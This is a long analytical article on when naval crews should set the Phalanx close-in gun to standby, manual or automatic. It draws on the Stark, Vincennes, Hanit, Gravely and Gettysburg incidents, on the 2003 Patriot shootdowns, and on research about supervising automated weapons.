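| A friendly fighter approaches low after the attack | Hold fire, then Phalanx to manual | Gun operator, then TAO | Fires only if the operator does |

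The order to switch to automatic comes when the jet turns, about two minutes before launch if the pilot acts like the one who attacked *Stark*. The operator can carry it out in a few seconds. By the time the receiver detects the missile, the gun is already in automatic, and the TAO can concentrate on turning the ship and launching chaff.

If the fleet commander had left the frigate in posture 2, the captain could have raised the posture on entering the Gulf and reported the change. If neither had raised it, the TAO would have had a gun without its firing devices when the jet turned. The captain's right of self-defense would still have applied, but the missile might have arrived before the crew could install the devices.

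The frigate's battle orders also have a gap, because they cover when the TAO should put the gun in automatic but not when to take it out. After an attack, the TAO may expect a second missile and want to stay in automatic, just as friendly fighters arrive to chase the attacker. The captain should have written down who may return the gun to manual and what they must know first, for instance that the sky is clear of missiles or that a friendly aircraft is coming within range.

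## Are there safer settings between standby and automatic?

Phalanx crews can keep much of automatic mode's speed in several ways without letting the gun fire on its own at anything that passes its three tests. The simplest is to leave the gun in manual with an alert operator at the remote panel.

### Manual with someone at the console

As calculated earlier, the gun may lose almost no firing time if the operator is alert, but it can lose more while the operator waits for permission. If the operator calls the TAO only after the "recommend fire" indication and gets an answer four seconds later, the missile has flown another 1.2 km and is almost too close for the gun to be effective. The TAO should therefore give permission when the track first appears, or at the start of the watch.

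The safety of friendly forces depends on how good the operator's information is, so it helps if the operator can hear the air controllers talking to returning pilots.

This setting fails if the operator is away, tired or overwhelmed. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the sailors on watch in USS *Gettysburg*'s combat information center to understand what was happening when the cruiser shot down a friendly jet in December 2024. A Phalanx operator in the same room would have been just as vulnerable to those factors.

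### Automatic with an operator ready to hold fire

The crew can instead put the gun in automatic and have the operator watch for friends, which adds no delay against missiles. A friendly jet flying at an Exocet's 600 miles an hour reaches the distance at which Phalanx opens fire about 14 seconds after Phalanx detects it. That is plenty of time to press a button but very little to identify the jet, so the operator has to know already that a friend is on the way.

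The operator may also stop the gun from firing at a real missile, especially after a day of watching friendly jets fly past. A call to cease fire may not get through either. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that people in the CIC ignored or did not hear such calls. *Gettysburg* was firing long-range missiles, and a close-in gun leaves even less time to call for a stop, so the person with the veto has to be at the panel.

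### Limits on direction, speed and range

A crew can also decide beforehand what the gun may fire at. American policy on autonomous weapons favors limits of this kind. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* calls for weapons that complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If they can't, they should break off or get the operator's input.

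Ships already have directions in which their guns must not fire, such as where the ship's own structure is in the way. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for ships' combat system manuals, requires those manuals to list each weapon's "non-firing and unclear zones". A Phalanx crew may be able to add a temporary zone around a friendly ship, but this is an inference.

Such a zone would quickly go out of date. Suppose the crew blocks 20 degrees centered on a friend three nautical miles away, and the friend crosses their line of sight at 20 knots. The friend leaves the zone after about a minute and a half. A zone fixed relative to the bow also swings away whenever the ship turns. Someone, or the ship's computer, has to keep moving the zone, and until they do, the ship has a gap in its defenses that no longer protects the friend. The method suits ships that keep a steady formation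 but is nearly useless for aircraft.

Speed limits protect some aircraft better than others. An Exocet flies at about 520 knots, so a minimum target speed of 400 knots would let the gun engage it but not a jet that has slowed down to land. The limit would also have excluded both aircraft that Phalanx is known to have shot down, the Learjet at a planned 250 knots and the A-6E at 340. But both were towing practice targets at the same speed, so the gun could not have engaged the targets either. On patrol there are no towed targets to exclude, but the gun could still engage a friendly fighter flying at full speed.

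A high minimum speed has become a bigger drawback since 1987, because crews now also worry about slow drones. The current Block 1B gun has an infrared camera partly so that it can engage slow aircraft, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*. A captain who expects both drones and missiles might keep the high minimum for automatic fire and have an operator deal with anything slower.

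Shortening the range at which the gun opens fire gives up too much defense for too little safety. If the gun held fire until the missile was 1 km away instead of 1.5 km, it would lose half of the 3.3 seconds when it is most useful, and its stray rounds would still fly more than 5 km.

### Control through the ship's combat system

None of these limits identifies whose aircraft the gun is tracking. The ship's combat system, the software that connects its sensors and weapons, can help with that. FAS describes a Phalanx improvement called Baseline 2C, which lets the ship's command system control the gun's sensors, mode and "doctrine", meaning rules that the crew enters in advance. The military specification mentions a function for entering these rules by hand to adjust and select the combat system's automated reactions. A hypothetical rule would be to engage automatically any track that is faster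 than 450 knots, is heading for the ship and has not answered an IFF query.

The US Navy has two main systems of this kind. The Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS), on carriers and amphibious ships, combines tracks from several radars, the radar-warning receiver and IFF. The crew can set it to recommend engagements or to fire on its own. Aegis does similar work on cruisers and destroyers, with a more powerful radar and longer-range missiles, and Phalanx is one of the weapons in the Aegis combat system. The Aegis rules for Phalanx are not public, so the claim that they can include an IFF check is an inference.

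This should protect friends much better than the gun's own tests, and the software probably adds little delay, though no figure for the delay appears to be public. But a friendly jet with a broken transponder can't answer an IFF query, so IFF can't distinguish it from a missile, which never answers. If the ship's own IFF equipment is broken, the ship can't use it to identify any friendly aircraft.

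The War Zone reports that *Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing in several ways, including showing stale data and not matching replies to radar tracks shared between ships. The data link with the aircraft and other ships had also been down for about three hours earlier that evening, according to Air Force Times. Around the same time, the crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so a helicopter could land, and the early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. An automatic rule would have had to use the same bad data, in which the two friendly jets were "unknown".

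The fault affected more than one ship. A Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the IFF problem in Aegis was "across the board". Another said the Navy had spent over $55 million since the shootdown correcting deficiencies in the system.

The newest public test results are not reassuring either. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), published in March by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, covers both systems' parent programs. Its chapter on Aegis, DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, describes exercises in which the cruiser USS *Chosin* tracked targets, sometimes while sharing radar data with a destroyer. The exercises revealed performance problems in both Aegis and the data-sharing network. The testers judged one recent version of Aegis not operationally suitable because of low reliability and availability. That finding concerns how often the system works,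 and its effectiveness in defending a ship when it does work is classified.

SSDS has a similar record. DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS) Mk 2 Integrated Combat Systems* mentions shortfalls on the carrier *Gerald R. Ford*, but the details are classified. Some dock landing ships deployed with a version that had completed one of nine planned operational tests. A new version will bring major changes to the system's engagement doctrine, and the Navy plans to start operational testing in fiscal 2027.

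A Phalanx under either system still has more information than one working alone. But the captain needs to know on every watch whether IFF is working and what the gun will do if it loses its connection to the combat system. If the gun falls back on its own three tests, friends lose the extra protection just when the ship has equipment trouble.

### Return routes for friendly aircraft

It may be easier to keep friendly aircraft away from the guns. A strike group can agree in advance on a route, height and speed for aircraft returning to the carrier, and tell every ship. Navies publish little about these routes, but Phalanx rounds travel up to 5,500 meters, so a route that stays three nautical miles (5,556 meters) from every escort would keep aircraft out of reach of even stray rounds, whatever mode the guns were in.

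The carrier is the exception, because it also has Phalanx and the aircraft must land on it. A high minimum target speed helps there, since a jet about to land flies slowly. An enemy who learns the route could send a missile along it, so the crew should not treat everything on it as friendly.

Routes also fail when a ship's watch does not know which aircraft are still in the air. On the night of the *Gettysburg* shootdown, the carrier's air wing had prepared an air defense brief, but Air Force Times reports that it was not fully approved and did not reach every unit. Commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group against drones and missiles, and observers on *Gettysburg* came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. The cruiser had also spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. The jet it shot down was approaching the carrier to land, where any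 ship in the group should have expected friendly aircraft, but an agreed route would not have helped because the crew thought none were still flying.

### Calibration, faults, drills and turning the ship

A fast setting is useless if the gun misses, so crews check its aim with a pre-action calibration, a short firing at an imaginary target. FAS's *Pre-Action Calibrations*, a Navy training sheet on larger guns, explains that the crew measures where the rounds land on average and corrects for the error. The sheet adds that the firing can expose broken equipment before a fight.

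Phalanx crews also fire pre-action calibrations. In 2008 the crew of the carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* had to fire one every month while under way (Watts, 2008, *TR conducts CIWS PAC fire during underway qualifications*). *Wasp conducts CIWS PACFIRE* (Stokes, 2011) gives the same interval and quotes a petty officer who said the test made sure that the radars and guns were aligned. *Stark*'s crew had let eight weeks pass without one. The practice continues in wartime. The US military video *USS Bainbridge Conducts a CWIS Pre-Action Calibration* (DVIDS, 2026) shows a destroyer firing one on 19 March 2026 during Operation Epic Fury.

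The people who choose the setting also have to be told about faults. *Gettysburg*'s crew did not properly report the IFF failures up the chain of command. According to The Washington Times (2025), the watch in the CIC also changed while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know IFF was malfunctioning. A captain who relies on a combat-system rule should have the outgoing watch report the state of IFF at every handover. If IFF fails, the captain should order the gun back to manual unless the danger of attack is high enough to justify automatic without it.

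The Navy's trainers already check crews against their battle orders. They could also time the ordinary watch as it switches Phalanx from standby to manual, then to automatic, and back again, because crews that practice only the switch to automatic will be slow to undo it. The drill should include a friendly aircraft arriving during an attack and a day when IFF doesn't work.

The gun must also be able to point at the missile. Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS* says the gun can turn 150 degrees to either side of its center line. On a ship like *Stark*, whose only Phalanx faced aft, that means it can't aim within 30 degrees of either side of the bow. The two Exocets came from 30 degrees left of the bow, at the edge of this blind area. A 20-degree turn might have let the gun aim at them, but at an assumed two degrees a second it would take ten seconds, plus the time to give the order and move the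 rudder. A subsonic missile arrives about 18 seconds after Phalanx detects it, so the bridge should start turning on the first warning. The Navy's instructors advised captains to include a "battle maneuvering philosophy" in their orders, which would let the officer on the bridge turn without waiting for the captain.

### When "ready" means different things

Mode confusion occurs when people think a machine is in one state but it is in another. For example, a captain may use "ready" to mean that an operator can fire Phalanx at once, while the watch takes it to mean that the gun has power and ammunition. The watch could then report a gun in standby as ready, and the captain might not discover the misunderstanding until a missile arrives.

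Official terms have not always prevented confusion. For example, the notes on weapon posture 1 are contradictory. West Coast sailors also still knew the postures by their old name, "Fire Breaks", so two officers from different coasts could describe the same order differently.

"Manual" is also ambiguous. TWZ lists three modes for Phalanx: fully manual, semi-automatic with human approval, and fully automatic. What the Navy calls "AAW manual" matches the semi-automatic mode, while "fully manual" presumably means aiming the gun by hand, as crews can now do against small boats. "Automatic" has a second meaning in the military specification, where it describes how a combat system pairs a threat with a weapon, which need not include firing. When the combat system controls Phalanx, the gun operator and the officer who enters the rules could each believe that the other decides when the gun may fire.

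The Navy wants battle orders to leave "no doubt as to the CO's intentions". Simple spoken routines would help more than another set of terms. The TAO can order the mode by its full name, the operator can read it back from the panel, and the outgoing watch can report it at each handover. A full report, such as "Phalanx is in AAW manual, operator at the panel, permission to fire", takes five seconds.

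### Alarms that crews learn to ignore

Even an accurate missile alarm can be wrong nearly every time it sounds, because attacks are so rare. Suppose a ship's receiver gives ten false missile alarms a day. At the rough Gulf rate of one attack per ship every 1,600 days, the crew would hear about 16,000 false alarms for each real one. Switching off the sound, as *Stark*'s operator did, would almost always seem sensible, but the operator would then have to be looking at the right part of a screen to notice a missile.

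The same thing could happen to Phalanx's own warnings. If friendly jets often set off "recommend fire", operators will learn to discount it, and manual will lose much of its advantage over standby. Others may get used to firing whenever it appears, which would make manual little safer than automatic.

Raising the threshold or requiring two sensors to agree would reduce false alarms, but either change would also make the system more likely to miss a real missile or report it late. Most ships would probably do better to keep a distinct sound for the few signals that mean a missile is in the air, and to let nobody silence it without first telling the tactical action officer (TAO). If the TAO agrees to silence it, a second person should watch the screen.

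### Choosing among the settings

For a patrol on which attack is possible but unlikely, manual mode with a manned console is probably the best choice, because it adds little risk to friends and only slightly delays the ship's response. When attack looks likely, automatic mode with a high minimum speed and a working IFF check is better. Return routes help in either case.

The table's delay for posture 2 comes from the U.S. Navy's slide. The other delays and most of the judgments about protection are inferences from the ranges and incidents above.

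| Setting | Who fires | Added delay | Protection for friends | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture 2, firing devices not installed | Nobody | Possibly several minutes | Almost complete | Missile arrives before the crew can install them |
| Standby | Nobody | About 30 seconds | Almost complete | Nobody notices the threat in time |
| Manual, operator at the console | Operator | 0 to 3 seconds with permission given in advance | As good as the operator's information | Operator is absent or waits for permission |
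| Automatic, operator ready to hold fire | Gun | None | Good only if the operator already knows a friend is coming | Operator hesitates, or stops the gun against a real missile |
| Automatic with blocked sectors | Gun | None outside the sector, no fire inside it | Good for ships in steady formation | Friend moves out of the sector, or a missile comes through it |
| Automatic with a high minimum speed | Gun | None against fast missiles | Good for slow aircraft, none for fast jets | Gun ignores a slow drone |
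| Automatic under combat-system rules | Gun, within the ship's rules | Probably small | Good while IFF and shared tracks work | Friend appears as "unknown" |
| Automatic with agreed return routes | Gun | None | Good for aircraft that keep to the route | Watch does not know that friends are still in the air |

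## How have ships handled the choice since Stark?

American commanders changed the rules of engagement in the Gulf within four weeks of the attack on *Stark* on 17 May 1987. One of the findings the U.S. Navy released from Sharp's report, which he signed on 12 June, is that the rules had been modified since the attack, but it does not describe the changes. The old rules already gave captains the right to defend their ships before being hit, so the changes can't have introduced that right. More likely, they clarified when a captain could treat an approaching aircraft as hostile, but this is a guess.

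Sharp's recommendations might show whether the Navy also changed its orders for the gun, but almost all are blacked out. The few legible ones concern medals and a claim against Iraq for damages. On 19 June General George Crist, head of US Central Command, wrote that he would soon carry out three recommendations, which he identified only by number, and would carry out a fourth periodically. In July Admiral Carlisle Trost, then head of the Navy, sent others to several commands, including the one responsible for ships' weapon systems. One of the blacked-out recommendations may well deal with Phalanx.

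Popular accounts are more definite. Cole writes in *The Phalanx CIWS Fires 75 Rounds Per Second* that after *Stark* the Navy required ships to keep the gun in automatic in combat zones. He gives no source, and no such order appears to be public. He also calls *Stark*'s gun functional without mentioning its wiring fault.

Later practice, as far as it is known, counts against a blanket requirement. *Missouri* was in a combat zone off Kuwait in February 1991, but according to Parken her guns were in standby until a missile was on its way. According to the Navy's slides on weapon postures, written in 1995 or later, automatic engagement is at "command discretion". A stricter rule could have applied for a year or two, or only in the Gulf, and then lapsed, but without the order itself the claim is unconfirmed.

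### USS Vincennes, 1988

Less than fourteen months after the attack on *Stark*, an American cruiser in the same region made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, USS *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Iranian fighters used the same airport, and the cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14. About seven minutes after takeoff, Captain Will Rogers fired two long-range missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

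The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's systems had collected the right information and that people had misread it. The recorded data showed the aircraft climbing and answering IFF queries with a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and had answered with a military one. The military code probably came from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the query pointed at the airfield after the Airbus flew on. Most of the radio warnings went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor.

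Humans controlled the decision to fire throughout. Rogers told his superior that he intended to fire if the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, and the superior agreed on condition that Rogers warn it first. Rogers then waited until it was about 10 miles away and turned the firing key himself. The missiles hit the Airbus about eight miles from the ship and more than 12,000 feet up, far beyond the range of a Phalanx in any mode.

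Many people have argued that the *Stark* incident made captains like Rogers more willing to fire. The argument is reasonable, because the rules had changed and the Navy had ended the careers of two officers who failed to defend their ship in time. Every captain bound for the Gulf must have known this. The Navy did not discipline Rogers, which could have made later captains more willing to fire too.

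The best evidence against the argument is the frigate USS *Sides*, which was nearby and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain, David Carlson, had the same rules and the same memory of *Stark*, but he judged that the aircraft was not a threat. The obvious difference is that *Vincennes* was in a gunfight and *Sides* was not. The attack on *Stark* the year before could still have made both captains readier to fire without being enough on its own to make Carlson do it. But the comparison suggests that the fight with the gunboats influenced Rogers' decision more than *Stark* did.

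### INS Hanit, 2006

The clearest report of a ship leaving her defenses off to protect friendly aircraft comes from Israel. On the evening of 14 July 2006, two days into Israel's war with Hezbollah, Hezbollah fired two missiles from the Lebanese shore. One, a C-802 anti-ship missile, hit the Israeli corvette INS *Hanit* about ten miles off the coast, killing four sailors. The other hit a small merchant ship. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *US Navy Hezbollah attack lessons LCS* (2006), *Hanit* carried a Phalanx, 64 Barak short-range defensive missiles, chaff, decoys and jammers. Public accounts do not describe her using any of them against the C-802.

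The Israeli navy gave its first explanation the next day. According to Greenberg, in *Inquiry*, the initial investigation found that the ship had a system that could automatically intercept any approaching missile or aircraft, but that the navy had not activated it because many Israeli aircraft were flying in the area. The investigation also found that the navy had not known of any missile threat there. Navy sources said they would have switched the system on if they had known Hezbollah had such missiles.

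A fuller investigation by Nir Maor, a reserve brigadier general, gave a different account. According to Greenberg's *Ship crew didn't realize missile threat*, an officer on *Hanit* had switched off some of its defenses about an hour before the attack without telling the ship's commander. The crew had also not told him about a fault in one of the main radars. David Ben Ba'ashat, the head of the navy, called the officer's action a major problem but attributed it to the navy's general assessment that there was no missile threat.

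The decision was the navy's policy in the first account and one officer's choice in the second. Both could be true if the navy let ships leave the system off and the officer did so, perhaps because of the aircraft, but this is in neither account. The second account deserves more weight on who acted, because Maor had much more time to investigate. It is weaker evidence about the reason, because Ben Ba'ashat explained why the officer might have felt safe without the defenses but not what he gained by switching them off.

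It is also unclear which defenses were off. The system described on the first day could have been Barak, Phalanx or both. The Washington Examiner's *Don't Blame the Ship*, citing the trade newspaper Defense News, reports that an electronic warfare officer put "active defense systems" in standby. According to a forum post on StrategyPage, apparently a copy of the same Defense News report, Barak was deactivated and Phalanx was working but in standby. The post is weak evidence of the gun's mode, though it fits the other accounts.

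The navy itself therefore reportedly gave friendly air traffic as a reason. A text on DefenceTalk's *Committee* mentions talk of "service interoperability issues", meaning trouble between the navy and the air force. It adds that nothing official was ever released about this, which overlooks the explanation given on the first day.

But the risk to friendly aircraft was decisive only because the navy thought there was nothing to defend against. Under the break-even rule, if the chance of attack is zero, any risk to friends is enough reason to keep automatic mode off. The navy sources conceded this when they said that knowing about the missiles would have changed the decision, even though the risk to the aircraft would have been the same.

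The navy's mistake was to underestimate the threat, despite some evidence that should have raised its estimate. People in the navy had discussed in 2003 whether Hezbollah had the C-802, and an officer raised the possibility again on the morning of the attack, but the prevailing view was that the threat was "imaginary and unfounded". The navy did not need to be sure that the missiles existed to justify using automatic mode. With the invented values used earlier but ten times as much friendly traffic, which may be closer to the situation off Lebanon, keeping the guns in automatic all the time would be better than never using that mode if the chance of attack on a given day was above about 1 in 93.

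Ben Ba'ashat also said that the missile would have hit *Hanit* even with the systems on, because two other ships in the area had mistaken the missile for an Israeli aircraft. This is a good argument about weapons that people have to release, but it doesn't apply to a Phalanx in automatic, which does not check whether the aircraft it is tracking is friendly. The post on StrategyPage also disputes his conclusion, saying that the radar fault reduced only the detection range and that the crew could still have detected the missile if they had used the radar properly. Neither claim establishes whether a gun in automatic would have hit the missile.

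UPI's *Israel Probes Naval Missile Defense Failure* (2006) reports that a naval inquiry recommended against penalizing the senior officers aboard. The navy also decided to address the underlying mistake by holding discussions in which officers would raise possibilities that sounded far-fetched.

### USS Gravely, January 2024

*Gravely* is the only one of the four cases in which a close-in gun fired, and the gun apparently worked as designed. At about 11:30 p.m. on 30 January 2024, Houthi forces in Yemen fired an anti-ship cruise missile toward the Red Sea. CENTCOM (2024), the American command for the Middle East, announced that the destroyer had shot the missile down and that there were no injuries or damage, but did not name the weapon used. A senior defense official then confirmed that the weapon was Phalanx and that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship, according to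 Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024).

Lendon's CNN report *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship* describes this as the first use of Phalanx in the conflict. American destroyers in the area had previously stopped such missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN reporting quoted in TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. A missile flying at 300 meters a second takes about 49 seconds to cover eight nautical miles and about 6 seconds to cover one.

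Nobody has explained publicly why the missile got so close. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain interviewed by Military Times, suggested it may have flown too low for the ship to detect until it was well inside the range of her longer-range missiles. He also thought the crew might have tried the five-inch gun and missed.

The gun's mode is also unknown. Naval News' *Close Call in the Red Sea* suggests it was in automatic because, it says, Phalanx moves to that mode "in hot regions and under heightened stress". But someone in the crew has to select the mode in any region, so the article is inferring it from how crews might be expected to use the gun, and it calls its own analysis speculative.

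The distance doesn't show whether Phalanx was in automatic or manual. One nautical mile is 1,852 meters, almost exactly the 2,000 yards at which Phalanx opens fire according to Naval Gazing, so any successful engagement should take place at about that range or closer. An alert operator in manual could have fired at nearly the same moment. The Red Sea was dangerous enough in January 2024 that a captain might well have chosen automatic, which is a reason to think it likely but doesn't show that it happened.

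How dangerous it was depends on what counts as an attack. A chart in the *Gettysburg* investigation, described by Air Force Times, lists more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces between October 2023 and December 2024. If six American warships were in the area throughout, as assumed for the Gulf in 1987, that gives about 2,650 ship-days, or one attempt per ship every 13 days. By the earlier table, keeping the gun in automatic is better than switching on warning when attacks come more often than once every 97 days, even if the crew switches in time in 90 percent of attacks. If each attempt counts as an attack, *Gravely*'s captain should have kept the gun in automatic.

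But the longer-ranged weapons stopped most of what came at the ships, and Phalanx helps only against what gets past them. *Gravely*'s appears to be the only publicly known American Phalanx kill of that period. If that was the only missile to get so close, the gun was needed once in about 2,650 days, and a captain with a reliable crew should then have kept it out of automatic and switched to it on warning. Counting only the missiles that get close fits the gun's purpose better, although it makes the captain depend on the outer defenses working and on the crew noticing when they don't. Friendly aircraft were also not always nearby, and a destroyer patrolling alone with no friends in the air loses nothing by using automatic, whatever the rate of attack.

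### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Less than eleven months later, in the same waters, *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The faults in the ship's IFF and data link made a mistake more likely, but the Navy's investigation mainly blamed the captain for the decision to fire. According to The War Zone, his crew had mistaken the jet, which was fitted out as a tanker, for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile.

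Real missiles and drones had attacked the group that evening, after American strikes on Yemen and sooner than the crew expected. *Gettysburg* directed the group's air defense, but she had rejoined the group only about three days before and had taken no part in planning the strikes. Her captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators he was surprised when commanders reassigned strike jets to defend the ships, and he had called his superiors to object. The crew fired at a second jet, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it. They targeted a third but did not fire. Air Force Times reports that the strike group's lawyer was the first on its staff to notice a problem, after seeing friendly tracks where the crew had reported a missile.

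The published findings treat the shooting as a human decision. Investigators wrote that the decision was wrong "when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain, but accepted that earlier decisions, some of them not his, had constrained him. No public account attributes the shooting to an automatic engagement or gives the mode of the cruiser's Phalanxes. Breaking Defense (2025) describes the report on the shooting as the most heavily redacted of the four that the Navy released on *Truman*'s deployment, so any recommendation the combat system made to the crew could still be secret.

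*Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* were both Aegis cruisers under attack, and each captain fired long-range missiles at an aircraft that his crew had misidentified. The crew of *Vincennes* misreported correct data, while on *Gettysburg* parts of the equipment had failed, and investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of what it displayed. Telling crews to trust their displays would therefore have helped on *Vincennes* but done harm on *Gettysburg*. Checking the one fact on which the decision rested, such as whether the aircraft was descending or whether all the jets had landed, would have helped both crews.

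It is unclear whether the Navy dismissed Hodges. Air Force Times reports that he was relieved in January 2025, which in the Navy can mean either a dismissal or a normal handover. The Washington Times writes that he left after a standard two-year tour and that the redacted report does not state whether the Navy fired him for cause. The Navy has kept other penalties secret. A Navy officer told The War Zone and other reporters that the Navy has also started 15 training initiatives.

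### Cases from 2025 and 2026

No public account of a naval engagement in 2025 or 2026 appears to state which mode a crew chose for a close-in gun, or why. The calibration firing on the destroyer *Bainbridge* in March 2026 does not show which mode the crew used on patrol.

Turning the ship is a safer alternative to firing, but it carries some risk. On 28 April 2025 *Truman* turned hard to avoid an incoming ballistic missile, and a fighter and the tractor towing it fell overboard from her hangar. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the loss mainly to brake failure on the jet, made worse by poor communication between the bridge and the crews handling aircraft. Turning was still the right response to the missile, but a carrier can lose an aircraft this way if the hangar gets no warning. A frigate like *Stark*, with no jets aboard, could have turned at much less risk.

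### Is there a swing between too little caution and too much?

*Stark* and *Hanit* appear to have done too little, and *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* too much, but the later ships may not have been overcorrecting for the earlier ones. The table sets out what is known about the four ships after *Stark*.

| Ship | State of the defenses | Who decided | Reported reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
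| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Long-range missiles ready, gun irrelevant | Captain | Crew thought an airliner was an attacking fighter | 290 civilians killed, captain not disciplined |
| *Hanit*, 2006 | Some defenses off, Phalanx reportedly in standby | Navy or an officer aboard | Friendly aircraft nearby, no missile threat expected | Missile hit, four sailors killed |
| *Gravely*, January 2024 | Phalanx ready to fire, mode unknown | Unknown | Not public | Missile destroyed |
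| *Gettysburg*, December 2024 | Long-range missiles ready, gun's mode unknown | Captain | Crew thought a friendly jet was a missile | Jet lost, both aviators survived |

The alternation is weak evidence. If each of the four failures from *Stark* to *Gettysburg* had been equally likely to involve too little caution or too much, they would still have alternated one time in eight. The pattern also depends on including *Hanit*, an Israeli ship. Without it, the first American failure involved too little caution and the next two involved too much. *Hanit*'s crew had no obvious reason in 2006 to be correcting for an American mistake in 1988, and *Gettysburg*'s crew had no obvious reason to be correcting for *Hanit*.

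The cases are also famous because something went wrong or nearly did. They leave out thousands of patrols on which a crew chose a mode and nothing happened, as well as most near misses. Only *Hanit* and *Gravely* bear on the mode of a close-in gun, but the reports about *Hanit* are secondhand and *Gravely*'s mode is unknown. In the two cases where crews abandoned too much caution, people fired long-range missiles, so those cases can't show that crews had become too willing to use automatic. The guns on *Jarrett* and *Yūgiri* hit friendly forces in the 1990s, but *Yūgiri* was Japanese and its gun was probably in manual.

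The swing from *Stark* to *Vincennes* is the only one with a plausible cause, because both ships belonged to the same navy and the rules of engagement changed between the two incidents. Testing that explanation would require the text of the changes and some record of how often captains in the Gulf warned, targeted or fired on aircraft before and after May 1987.

The crews' expectations explain the failures better than what had happened to another ship years earlier. *Stark*'s officers did not believe that an Iraqi pilot would shoot, and the Israeli navy did not believe that Hezbollah had the missile. The crews of *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* had been under fire minutes or hours before, and each mistook an aircraft for an attacker. These cases are too few to prove either explanation, but this one doesn't require one navy to have learned from another. It also fits *Sides*, whose captain was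 not in a fight and correctly left the airliner alone.

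## What does the practice show about delegating authority to machines?

When a close-in gun is set to automatic, people decide when, where and against what it may fire, rather than deciding on each shot.

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, counts close-in guns among the autonomous weapons already in use. Because users of these weapons can't know the specific target or the exact moment of a strike, the ICRC argues that commanders must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. A captain who orders the gun into automatic mode would have to consider every aircraft that might fly low and fast toward the ship before somebody changes the mode.

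That description assumes that someone makes the earlier choice. On *Stark*, no released finding identifies anyone who decided that the gun should be in standby that evening. A gun can be in automatic for equally poor reasons, such as the last watch having left it there.

The captain also made only part of the decision, since engineers wrote the gun's tests years earlier and a technician may have set its speed limits.

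### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The clearest evidence comes from the U.S. Army's Patriot, a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles, at far longer range than Phalanx. Its crews can approve each engagement or let the system fire by itself. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly jets in less than two weeks, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down as it returned to its base in Kuwait on 23 March 2003. According to the British inquiry, Patriot classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes on radars, using criteria that were too broad. The Tornado did not answer IFF queries, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew controlled the decision to fire, but the inquiry noted that such crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The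 inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the Tornado was changing course.

On 2 April another battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the case in his book *Army of None* (2018). The battery was in its automatic mode for ballistic missiles, but its launchers were in standby and could not fire. When a track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" so the crew would be prepared to engage. Nobody gave an order to fire, but once the launchers were ready, the system needed no further approval and launched.

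Scharre believes that the track was false, probably caused by radar interference, and that the missiles found White's jet only after launch. In other accounts, the system mistook the jet itself for a missile. Either way, the order to go to "ready" was in effect the decision to fire, and the officer who gave it apparently did not know that.

A ship has similar layers in the gun's firing devices, ammunition feed and mode. If a crew selects automatic mode first and relies on another layer to keep the gun safe, whoever removes that layer frees the gun to fire, but may see this as routine preparation.

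In a 2005 summary of its review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missile attacks. Patriot shot down two coalition jets, or about one for every 20,000 flights. But those jets were nearly one in five of its targets, counting the nine missiles and the two jets together. When friends greatly outnumber enemies, even a weapon that rarely makes mistakes will fire a noticeable share of its shots at friends.

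The rate is only a rough guide. Many of those flights never came near a battery, so the risk to those that did must have been higher. The rate also cannot be used to estimate the unknown rate for Phalanx, which has a different radar and a much shorter range. The board called for more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to software, displays and training.

### What it takes to supervise a weapon

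After the shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defense school asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to study how crews worked with the Patriot system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley concluded that designers and the Army had automated tasks without working out what job this left for the crew, and that training did not prepare people for that job. Crews practiced set drills, which made them quick at the console but did little to help them recognize when the software was wrong.

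Hawley argues that supervising an automated weapon takes more expertise than operating a manual one, because the supervisor has to understand both the tactical situation and the software's weaknesses. If a crew is poorly trained, he writes, a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice. He also doubts that people are good at watching for hours and then intervening at the right moment.

His findings should apply even more strongly to Phalanx, which gives its operator only seconds. Even a well-trained operator can't carefully judge an unfamiliar track in that time. But training can get operators into the habit of checking which aircraft are due back, and teach the TAO to take the gun out of automatic before they arrive.

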